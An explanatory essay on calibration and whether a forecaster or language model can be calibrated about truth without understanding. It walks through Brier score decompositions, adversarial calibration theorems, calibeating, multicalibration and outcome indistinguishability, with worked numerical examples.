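# Can a system be calibrated about truth without understanding?

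## What do calibration, truth and understanding mean here?

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely turn out to be true. The idea comes from statistics and weather forecasting. Researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can attach a probability to almost any sentence a person types. It is not obvious whether a system has to understand those sentences to be calibrated about them.

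A thermometer accurately tracks the temperature of a room without understanding heat. It needs only a physical link to the air around it. But it measures a single quantity, and its maker settled in advance what each reading stands for. The length and spelling of a sentence such as "The Danube flows through more countries than the Rhine" give no clue to whether it is true. The natural way to find out is to grasp what it says about the two rivers and compare that with what one knows of the map. A machine that gives good probabilities to thousands of such sentences may be doing something similar, or it may be using statistical patterns in the sentences that correlate with truth, without grasping what they say.

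### Calibration

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the classic test for a weather forecaster. On the days with a forecast of p, the frequency of rain should be close to p in the long run, and this should hold for every p that the forecaster uses. The version in machine learning is the same with "the answer is correct" in place of "it rains". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

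P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. A single wrong prediction made with 80% confidence doesn't show whether the system is calibrated, since a calibrated system should be wrong about a fifth of the time at that confidence.

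Nobody can check the formula exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and in a finite test most exact values come up at most once. The usual remedy is to group forecasts with similar confidence into bins, then calculate the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the average confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

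Suppose a system answers 100 quiz questions and states one of three levels of confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The system is overconfident when its stated confidence is 90%, well calibrated when it is 70% and underconfident when it is 50%. Researchers usually summarize these results with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

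The choice of bins affects the expected calibration error. If all 100 answers go into a single bin, the average confidence is 76% and the share correct is 73%, so the error falls to 0.03 even though the system has not changed. This happens because the overconfidence at the top partly cancels the underconfidence at the bottom. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) criticises the measure for this sort of instability. A small difference in this error between two systems therefore means little unless the bins were the same and held plenty of answers.

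### Discrimination and the Brier score

To show what calibration leaves out, Foster and Hart use an example in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. Another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on all of the first forecaster's 100% days, none of the 0% days, and half of the second forecaster's 50% days. But only the first forecaster helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

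The missing quality is discrimination, also called refinement or resolution, which is how well a forecaster separates the cases that come true from those that do not. A common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The first rain forecaster has an AUC of 1, which means perfect separation, and the second has 0.5, which means none. The quiz system above has an AUC of about 0.60, so its confidence is only a weak guide to which of its answers are right. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system could halve every probability it states without changing its AUC.

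The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a true outcome counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. In the rain example, the first forecaster scores 0, and the second, who is off by 0.5 every day, scores 0.25.

A few lines of algebra show where the score comes from. Take all the forecasts that share one value p, and let q be the fraction of them that come true. Their average squared gap is

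q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared distance between what the forecaster said and what happened. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group: zero if they all went the same way, and at its maximum of 0.25 if they split evenly. Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives

Brier score = calibration error + refinement error.

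(The calibration error here uses squared gaps, while the expected calibration error uses absolute gaps.) Both rain forecasters have zero calibration error, so the whole difference of 0.25 between them is refinement error, which is high when discrimination is poor.

Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two jobs, sorting days into bins and then putting a number on each bin. Calibration concerns only the numbers. A third forecaster who said 75% on the rainy odd days and 25% on the dry even days would have sorted the days perfectly, with zero refinement error, but chosen bad numbers, with a calibration error of 1/16. Bad numbers are easy to correct afterwards. If it rained on 40% of the days on which someone forecast 70%, one can replace each 70% with 40%. Changing the numbers doesn't help the forecaster who said 50% every day, because odd and even days are in the same bin and separating them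 takes some information about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore think expertise lies in the sorting. They also distrust calibration as a test of expertise because a forecaster can guarantee good calibration while knowing nothing about the weather.

Even good discrimination is far from proof of understanding. A two-line program that alternates between 100 and 0 would match the first forecaster's perfect score, and so would a device wired to a rain gauge that already held tomorrow's water. We can infer from good discrimination that information about the outcome reached the forecast, but not in what form.

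The Brier score also depends heavily on the base rate, the overall share of claims that are true. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives a three-part version of the decomposition that brings this out:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate).

Resolution is the weighted variance of the bins' success rates around the base rate, so it measures how much the sorting improves on treating every case alike. The quiz system's Brier score is 0.007 − 0.006 + 0.197 = 0.198. Someone who knew only that 73% of the answers were right, and gave 73% every time, would have scored 0.197, which is slightly better. On a set where 95% of the claims are true, giving 95% every time scores under 0.05, which looks excellent even though the forecaster hasn't distinguished true claims from false ones. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore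 not comparable.

A forecaster can have a high refinement error without being at fault. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates the information a forecaster lost by grouping unlike cases together from the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. Where rainy and dry days alternate, the person who always says 50% scores 0.25, all of it because they grouped the two kinds of day together. If a fair coin decided the weather, the same forecast would also score 0.25, but no one could do better in the long run.

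### Calibrated about what?

A probability of rain clearly refers to rain, but it is often unclear what a language model's probability refers to. Understanding why requires knowing a little about how these models work.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then transform these lists, producing intermediate values called activations. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge number of real texts, and after each prediction an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is called a base model. Developers usually then give it further training, called post-training, to make it follow instructions, please human raters or reason at length. To produce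 an answer, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

Such a system can most directly be calibrated about which words come next. Suppose that 95% of the texts containing "lightning never strikes" continue with "twice". A perfectly calibrated next-word predictor then gives "twice" a probability of 0.95. This forecast is about what people write, so it is still calibrated even though lightning often does strike the same place twice.

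A system may instead be calibrated about whether its own answer will be marked correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this sense in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. They assume a checker that marks each answer correct or incorrect, and they require that a fraction t of the answers given with confidence t be marked correct. Word probabilities do not supply this confidence directly, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer but split the probability between them. The system is also partly forecasting a fact about itself. A student who knows from experience that they get 90% of arithmetic questions and 60% of geography questions right could state those figures as their confidence and be calibrated without assessing any particular answer. A system can even make the forecast before it has an answer, as when Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer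 (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten models to predict whether they would get a multiple-choice question right.

A system can also be calibrated about whether a statement is true, whoever made it. For example, someone might give it the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and ask how likely it is to be true. The system's record of answering questions is of limited use here, and so is the popularity of the wording. This kind of calibration seems the most likely to require understanding, but it too can be achieved trivially. A system that always answers 50% is calibrated on a list with equal numbers of true and false statements. In experiments, "true" means in agreement with the labels someone attached to the statements, so mistakes in the labels count against a system that gets the facts right.

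The same model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Hu and colleagues describe models that are told in their prompt that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models answer 70% when asked for the probability, but when asked to flip the coin, they assign quite different probabilities to the words "heads" and "tails". Anyone who reports that a model "is calibrated" has to specify which number they compared with which outcome.

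### Three senses of understanding

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write. People disagree partly because they use the word "understand" in different senses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three tiers by what happens inside a model: forming concepts, connecting them into facts about the world, and finding a compact principle that replaces many memorised facts. A different division is more useful for questions about calibration, because each of its parts requires a different kind of evidence.

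*Inferential understanding* means treating statements according to what they mean. A system with it gives "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Peru's capital is Lima" the same probability, and gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. It never rates "Lima is a capital city" below "Lima is the capital of Peru", since the second implies the first. A calibrated system need not meet any of these conditions. It could give 70% to both a claim and its negation, as long as 70% of all the claims it rated at 70% were true. Evidence of inferential understanding therefore comes from how the probabilities change when someone rewords, negates or combines the statements.

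*Grounding* is the connection between words and the things they are about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never gets from a symbol to the thing it stands for, such as a horse. A language model that has only processed text seems to be in much the same position.

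Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that "grounding" covers several relations. Words have relations to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried", and a model can pick these up from text. The disputed relation is reference, such as the relation between the word "Paris" and the city. They argue that some models, particularly those post-trained on human feedback, can also have this relation without cameras or bodies, through the causal history that links their internal states to the world. On their account, a grounded model need not know what its words mean or have any conception of truth.

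Calibration scores are weak evidence for or against grounding. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts sending replies. It has never encountered the things the islanders write about, such as coconuts. If the messages had also recorded how events on the islands turned out, the octopus could have added accurate odds to its replies. Those odds would not settle whether its replies were about coconuts, which would depend on how it came to produce them and on which theory of meaning is right.

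*Self-knowledge* is access to one's own state of knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. A person knows whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while other people have to rely on outward signs. Philosophers call this privileged access. A model that reports low confidence on an obscure question may have detected a gap in its own knowledge, or it may have recognised that the question is obscure, which anyone could do.

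To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to compare the model with an outside observer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports such a test on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The models judged the temperature behind their own text no better than other models did, and no better than chance. A similar test for confidence would check whether a model predicts its own errors better than a second model can predict them from the same questions.

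*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires more than beating the observer. The report should also come from monitoring the process that produces the answer. A model could beat the observer just by working out its answer in advance and describing it, or by retrieving a fact about itself that training had stored. Either method would make it good at predicting its own mistakes, but it is debatable whether either counts as self-knowledge.

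## Can a forecaster that knows nothing be calibrated?

Yes, and the easiest way is to give the same forecast every day. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a person who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, because every day gets the same forecast and it rains on 30% of them. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, mentions this forecaster as a reason why calibration alone doesn't make forecasts good.

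This person does know the long-run frequency of rain, but they could start without it and count rainy days instead. One rule Dawid considers is to forecast a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after n days, r of them rainy. That gives 1/2 on the first day, then 2/3 if the first day was wet or 1/3 if it was dry. The forecasts approach the long-run frequency of rain, unless the share of rainy days keeps drifting and never settles on one.

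A language model can pass a calibration test in a similarly empty way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat a base model as a probability distribution p̂ over a finite set of plausible strings, some of them valid and the rest errors. Let |E| be the number of errors, and let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Their measure of miscalibration is

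δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|,

where p is the distribution of the training text. It is zero when the model and the data put the same total probability on the strings above the threshold. An auditor can estimate it by taking some training texts and some texts that the model has generated, and comparing the share of each that lies above the threshold.

Suppose the plausible strings are 365 sentences, each giving a different birthday for the same person, and the training data always give the right one. The threshold is 1/364. A uniform model gives every sentence a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so A is empty, both totals are zero and δ = 0, although the model states the wrong birthday 364 times out of 365. A model that always gives the right date also has δ = 0, because A contains only that date and both distributions put all their probability on it. A model that always gives the same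 wrong date has δ = 1. The condition therefore detects misplaced confidence but not ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that the uniform distribution satisfies it without any knowledge of the language. They also note that their condition, which uses only one threshold, is weaker than the expected calibration error.

### How an opponent can spoil a fixed rule

The counting rule is calibrated only for some sequences of weather. Dawid wondered whether a cleverer rule might be calibrated for every sequence, but thought it doubtful. He had proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. But the forecaster can be wrong about this. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such forecaster is calibrated for every possible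 sequence.

Imagine an opponent, the rainmaker, who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's rule, and so can work out each forecast in advance. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives the simplest version of the trick (with snow). The rainmaker makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It then rains on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one. Against the counting rule, the first six days go like this:

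| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Rain | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The pattern continues forever. It never rains when the forecast is 1/2 and always rains when the forecast is anything else. Yet it rains on half of all days and the forecasts approach 1/2, so someone who grouped all the forecasts near 50% would find them calibrated. The rainmaker's trick depends on treating 49.9% and 50% as separate forecasts. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, prove that if one pools neighbouring forecasts smoothly, some deterministic rules are calibrated on every sequence, even when the rainmaker sees the forecast first.

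With separate groups, the trick works as well against an expert's rule as against an ignorant one. For example, someone could ask a language model how likely each of thousands of statements is to be true, then keep only the true ones it rated below 50% and the false ones it rated at 50% or above. The model would look badly miscalibrated on those statements however much it knew, so poor calibration on questions chosen for a model's mistakes is weak evidence of ignorance.

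Belot shows that sequences like the rainmaker's are the norm in one mathematical sense. For any deterministic rule, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a meagre set, the standard topological notion of a negligible set. Dawid's forecaster, however, assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which it fails. The two results are consistent because topology and probability measure size differently, but Belot thinks the contrast counts against the view that rationality requires a forecaster to be so confident of its own calibration.

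### Guaranteed calibration by randomising

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, solved this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. For example, the forecaster might announce 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The rainmaker may know these probabilities and everything that has happened so far, but must choose the weather before seeing which number comes up. (A rainmaker who saw the number first could defeat the forecaster as before.) Foster and Vohra proved that, under these rules, a forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as they like on any sequence.

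The shortest proof dates from 1995. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, later wrote it up formally. It goes as follows.

1. Restrict the forecasts to a grid: 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. With N = 10, the forecaster may say 0%, 10%, 20%, ..., 100%.
2. Fix the number of days in advance. Each player now has a finite number of complete plans. A plan for the forecaster lists what to announce after every possible history.
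3. Make it a zero-sum game. At the end, the forecaster pays the rainmaker the calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and frequency.
4. Suppose that the rainmaker has to reveal their plan first, including any odds it uses. The forecaster can then work out the true probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest point on the grid. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error. Luck adds a little more, because frequencies stray from probabilities. If there are N³ days in about N groups, a typical group has N² days, and its frequency typically strays by no more than 1/(2N). The total is about 1/N.
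5. Apply the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a finite zero-sum game where both players may randomise, suppose a player can keep their expected loss down to v against each opposing plan when they know it in advance. Then they have a single randomised plan that keeps it down to v against all of them. The forecaster therefore has a plan that guarantees an error of about 1/N without knowing what the rainmaker will do.

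The last step is hard to believe at first, because the forecaster goes from knowing everything about the weather to knowing nothing. Foster and Vohra (2011) offer some intuition for it in *Calibration*. If the rainmaker had a randomised plan that no forecaster could stay calibrated against, and announced it, the forecaster would read the probabilities off the plan and use them as forecasts, so there can be no such plan. They conclude that calibration can't distinguish a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the true probabilities.

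Hart's argument proves that a plan exists but doesn't identify it, and there are too many plans to search. With eleven possible forecasts and only ten days, the forecaster has 11¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 1,066 digits. There are simple recipes, however, and Hart (2022), in slides also called *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describes one that he and Foster devised. For each forecast on the grid, the forecaster keeps a running gap, which is the number of rainy days on which they used that forecast minus the number there would have been if it were exactly right. If some forecast has a gap of zero, they announce that forecast. Otherwise, the gap at 0% must be positive, since it can't be negative, and the gap at 100% must be negative, since it can't be positive. Somewhere on the grid, then, a forecast with a positive gap is next to a higher one with a negative gap. The forecaster picks between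 these two at random, with odds that make the gaps cancel on average.

For example, suppose the forecaster has said 40% on 20 days, and it rained on 10 of them. Perfect calibration would have meant 8 rainy days, so the gap is +2. The forecaster has also said 50% on 20 days, and it rained on 9 of them, a gap of −1. They now announce 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. If it rains, the gap shrinks if they said 50% and grows if they said 40%. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. These effects nearly cancel on average whatever the rainmaker does, and in the long run the calibration error stays within the spacing of the grid, which is ten points here.

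The procedure uses no information about clouds, air pressure or the time of year. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because the forecaster is making up for past errors and makes no real prediction about tomorrow. They suggest that it helps explain why election forecasters and betting markets are well calibrated, though they don't claim that these forecasters consciously backcast.

Such forecasts can still be useful. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart describe a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears the local forecast. If the forecast is calibrated, the traveller can apply a personal rule, such as carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 70%. Otherwise, they first have to study the local record to find out what "70%" means there. The forecaster doesn't need to know any meteorology for the traveller to trust the number, but a more knowledgeable forecaster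 would save them from carrying the umbrella on so many dry days.

The guarantee is weak until the forecaster has run for a long time. Hart's bound guarantees an error of at most ten percentage points after 1,000 days, and at most one point after a million days, or about 2,700 years of daily forecasts. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, reviews attempts to do better. Classical methods keep the total error after T days to the order of T^(2/3), which agrees with Hart's figure. In 2025 Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent slightly and showed that no method can get it below about 0.544. Zhang turned their improvement into an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. The average error shrinks faster if one smooths over neighbouring forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that the best achievable total error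 is then of the order of √T. At that rate, one-point accuracy takes roughly 10,000 days, ignoring constant factors.

### Correcting the numbers and keeping the sorting

A good meteorologist who adopted one of these procedures would become calibrated but would no longer use what they knew about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. Their answer is "calibeating", which means beating a forecaster's Brier score by the amount of that forecaster's calibration error. The method replaces each of the expert's forecasts with the share of rainy days among the earlier days on which the expert made that same forecast.

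Take an expert who makes two kinds of forecast over 1,000 days.

| Expert's forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 40% | 500 | 50 | 10% |

Both forecasts are 30 points too high, which gives a calibration error of 0.09. Adding the refinement error of 0.165 gives the expert a Brier score of 0.255. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every day scores better, at 0.25, and someone who always gives the overall frequency, 35%, scores 0.2275. The expert does worse than both despite having separated days with a 60% frequency of rain from days with a 10% frequency. Changing the 90% forecasts to 60% and the 40% forecasts to 10% removes the calibration error and lowers the expert's score to 0.165.

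That correction uses hindsight, but calibeating does almost as well using only the days so far. If it has rained on six of the first ten "90%" days, the eleventh gets a forecast of 60%, and the figure is updated as the record grows. The early corrections are rough, but Foster and Hart prove that with k different forecasts over t days, correcting this way adds at most k(ln t + 1)/t to the score. Here that is 0.016, so the corrected forecasts score no worse than about 0.18, whatever the order of wet and dry days.

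The method uses only which days the expert gives the same label, so the corrected forecasts would be the same if the expert called the days "red" and "blue" instead of giving numbers. Similarly, any internal signal in a machine that tends to differ between true and false claims can be turned into a decent probability once someone keeps a record of how the claims turned out. Neither the machine nor the record-keeper has to know what the claims mean, but any expertise must already be in the signal.

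The guarantee doesn't ensure that the corrected forecasts are themselves calibrated, although Foster and Hart also give a randomised version that does. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) looks beyond the Brier score to all bounded proper scoring rules, meaning those with a limited penalty under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating the true probability. Calibration carries over to all of them, but calibeating may not, because one way of sorting the days can beat another under one rule and lose to it under a second. The running-average method does keep its guarantee for every rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that reducing calibration error to ε, while adding no more than ε² to the squared loss, takes on the order of 1/ε³ forecasts.

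### Forecasts without feedback

All of these procedures receive the outcome after each forecast. Dawid contrasts the weather forecaster, who learns every day whether yesterday's forecast came true, with someone who has to estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR. A language model answering questions is usually in the second position. It isn't told whether one answer was right before it gives the next, so it can't track the gap between its forecasts and the outcomes or copy the observed frequencies. It had plenty of feedback during training, but on other material, and that helps only if the new questions resemble the old. The Foster-Vohra theorem therefore doesn't explain how a model could be calibrated on a set of unrelated questions that it answers once.

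A forecaster that knows nothing can be calibrated even without feedback if the format of a test reveals the base rate. On a multiple-choice test with four options and one right answer per question, a system that gives every option 25% is certain to be calibrated, since exactly a quarter of the options are correct. The format of a true-or-false test doesn't reveal what share of the statements are true. If only 30% are true, a system that gives every statement 50% is off by 20 points, and it can't detect the error without feedback.

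Both of these systems give the same number every time. Suppose instead that a model, with no feedback, rates 500 new statements at 90% and another 500 at 30%, and that 450 of the first group and 150 of the second turn out to be true. The model is calibrated, and because its forecasts vary, it must also have some discrimination (its AUC is 0.81). This is much better evidence of knowledge than calibration in the rainmaker's game, because the model couldn't adjust its ratings to correct earlier errors and must have based them on something about the statements. But it could have used only the topic. If 90% of the geography statements and 30% of the medieval history statements were true, a model that had learned those rates from similar quizzes could get the same result by recognising the subject alone.

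## Do stricter forms of calibration require knowledge?

If it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain each day is calibrated over the whole record but not on the odd days alone. This suggests a stricter standard, which requires calibration on every recognisable part of the record as well as on the whole.

A forecaster can be calibrated on a few subsets of days and still miss a simple pattern. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days followed by two wet days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on the odd days and on the even days. But the forecasts fail on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then.

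### Every subset that a program can pick out

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, extended this idea to every selection rule that a computer program could carry out. A selection rule is any method of using the weather so far to decide whether the next day counts, such as "count the days after two dry ones." Dawid's standard, computable calibration, requires that if a rule selects infinitely many days, the average forecast on those days must approach the frequency of rain on them.

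Two forecasters who meet this standard on the same sequence must agree in the long run. Suppose Ann and Bob each use a program to calculate forecasts from past weather, and Ann's forecast is at least ten points above Bob's on infinitely many days. A third program can run both of theirs and select exactly those days. Ann's average forecast on them is at least ten points above Bob's, so the frequency of rain can't match both averages, and at least one of the forecasters fails the standard. The same argument works for any fixed gap, however small.

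Dawid (2004) suggests in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* that we might treat these agreed values as objective probabilities, but only relative to some body of information. A forecaster with a barometer must also be calibrated under extra selection rules, such as "count the days after the pressure fell", and may have to give different forecasts. If detailed enough information settled the weather completely, the right forecasts for someone who had it would all be 0% or 100%, but 30% could still be right for someone who knew only the past weather.

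Dawid's standard does seem to demand knowledge. When two dry days always follow two wet ones, only forecasts that approach 0% and 100% on the right days can pass. But no program can find the agreed values for every sequence, and on some sequences no program's forecasts pass.

Randomising gets round this, but it also makes calibration possible without knowledge again. Foster and Vohra describe a 2003 theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that for any list of selection rules, even an infinitely long one, some randomised scheme will be calibrated under every rule, whatever the weather does. One such list can include every rule that a program can carry out, so a forecaster can be calibrated under all of them without knowing any meteorology. The agreement theorem doesn't apply, because no program can reproduce random forecasts from the past weather.

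Foster and Vohra add that this guarantee applies only in retrospect. Someone who examines the record in the distant future will find that the forecasts were consistent with it. A guarantee that later forecasts will match what comes next is a stronger property, called merging, and would require calibration under uncountably many rules, more than even an infinite list could hold.

### Multicalibration

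Dawid's standard applies to an endless sequence, but someone might want to check a language model on a batch of a few thousand statements. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, a standard suited to batches. They were concerned with predictions about people, where good overall calibration can hide large errors about a minority.

One first chooses a family of groups, which may overlap. The forecasts are multicalibrated if, for every group S in the family and every forecast v,

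P(true | in S, forecast = v) ≈ v,

within some tolerance, ignoring combinations that are too rare to measure. The algorithm for achieving this starts by giving every case the same forecast. It then searches for a group and a forecast value where the share of true cases differs from the forecast by more than the tolerance, and changes those forecasts to the observed share. It repeats this until it finds no more such errors.

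For example, take 400 statements, of which half are about geography and half contain a number.

| | Contains a number | No number |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 80 of 100 true | 60 of 100 true |
| Other topics | 40 of 100 true | 20 of 100 true |

In this example, the family has three groups: the geography statements, the statements that contain a number, and all the statements. The tolerance is five points. A forecast of 50% for every statement is calibrated overall, because 200 of the 400 are true, and it has a Brier score of 0.25. But it is 20 points too low for the geography statements, so the algorithm starts with that group.

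| Step | Forecasts to change | Old forecast | New forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geography | 50% | 70% | 0.2300 |
| 2 | All statements still at 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.2100 |
| 3 | With a number, at 70% | 70% | 80% | 0.2075 |
| 4 | With a number, at 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.2050 |
| 5 | Geography, at 70% | 70% | 60% | 0.2025 |
| 6 | All statements at 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.2000 |

Each step lowers the Brier score by the fraction of statements it changes times the square of the correction. So if every step changes at least a tenth of the statements by at least five points, the process must end within 1,000 steps.

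Here the forecasts end up correct in all four boxes of the first table, although the family contains no group such as "geography with a number". That won't always happen. Suppose every statement in the top-left and bottom-right boxes were true and all the others false. Half of each group would then be true, so the algorithm would stop immediately at 50% for every statement, even though anyone who looked at topic and numbers together could separate true from false perfectly.

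In practice, the algorithm learns the shares from labelled examples, and its results carry over only to new statements from the same source. Finding the next error is trivial with three groups, but it is a hard learning problem if the family contains every group that a small program could recognise.

The knowledge needed for multicalibration depends on the family of groups. For example, a program can pick out statements that contain numerals without understanding them, but sorting statements by whether they contradict an atlas is close to checking whether they are true. At the extreme, if the family includes the group of all true statements, every true statement needs a forecast near 100%, because all the statements in that group are true regardless of their forecasts.

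### Forecasts that no test can tell from nature

In 2021 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues generalised this idea as outcome indistinguishability. Each statement is given a simulated truth value, drawn at random according to the forecast, so a statement rated 70% has a 70% chance of being labelled "true". A testing program then receives the statement with either its real or simulated truth value. The forecasts pass if no program in a chosen class can distinguish real from simulated values noticeably better than chance.

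The standard has four levels, depending on what else the test may inspect.

| Level | What the test may inspect besides the statement and its outcome |
|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The forecast for that statement |
| Oracle access | The forecasts for any statements it looks up |
| Code access | The forecasting program itself |

When the tests have no access to the forecasts, passing means having the right average forecast in every group the tests can recognise. With sample access, it means being multicalibrated on those groups. Dwork and colleagues show how to construct forecasts that pass at all four levels, but give evidence that passing with oracle or code access can take much more computation.

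A test with oracle access can check for some of what inferential understanding requires. Some calibrated systems give 70% to both a claim and its negation. The test can look up both forecasts and select the pairs whose forecasts add up to 140%. If the batch includes both members of every selected pair, exactly half of the selected statements are true, so the 70% forecasts fail.

### Betting against the forecaster

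One can also test forecasts by betting against them. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1, can't go into debt and bets at the odds the forecasts imply. Suppose the forecaster says 50% on days when it rains 60% of the time. If the sceptic can recognise those days and bets a fifth of their money on rain each time, they will have more than $500 million after 1,000 such days. Dawid considers this test stricter than computable calibration. A sceptic can also profit when frequencies settle down more slowly than chance allows, a flaw that calibration alone doesn't detect.

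*Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) proves that a forecaster can survive even this. Each day, the sceptic first announces what they would bet at every possible forecast. The forecaster then picks a forecast at random, using odds they choose. As in the Foster-Vohra theorem, the rainmaker knows these odds but not which forecast came up.

Suppose the sceptic trades tickets that pay $1 if it rains, with the forecast as the price. They buy one when the forecast is below 50% and sell one otherwise. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 49% and 50%. If it rains, the sceptic gains 51 cents or loses 50. If it stays dry, they lose 49 cents or gain 50. Their average gain is half a cent either way, and the forecaster can make it smaller by using forecasts that are closer together. If the forecaster halves this expected gain every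 day, the total stays below a cent forever. Vovk and Shafer use the minimax theorem to show that, for any bounded betting plan, the forecaster can choose forecasts at random with suitable odds. The sceptic's money then stays within a limit unless the random choices follow an extremely unlikely pattern.

If the sceptic's bets change gradually with the forecast, the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. If the sceptic would bet on rain at every forecast, the forecaster announces 100%, where that bet can't profit. If the sceptic would always bet against rain, the forecaster announces 0% for the same reason. Otherwise, there is some forecast at which the sceptic would bet nothing, and the forecaster announces that one. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer call this method defensive forecasting.

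The sceptic can divide the dollar among many betting strategies, so a forecaster who defeats the combination also defeats each strategy in it. Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, use related methods to guarantee many kinds of calibration, including calibration within chosen groups. After T forecasts, their error is at most of the order of 1/√T, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. (They smooth over small differences between forecasts, which defeats the rainmaker's usual trick.)

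Vovk and Shafer find it awkward to call such forecasts predictions, since they succeed whatever happens. They suggest calling them "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future". The forecaster must know the sceptic's plan and the past results, but needn't know anything about the weather.

### Tests that demand computing power

Sandroni proved a very general version of this result in 2003. If any test is decided after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some randomised method will pass it just as reliably on every sequence without knowing them. The theorem sets no limit on how much computing that method needs.

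In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) constructed a quick test that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass with high probability. Passing it on every sequence without that knowledge is at least as hard as finding the prime factors of large numbers, and no one has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

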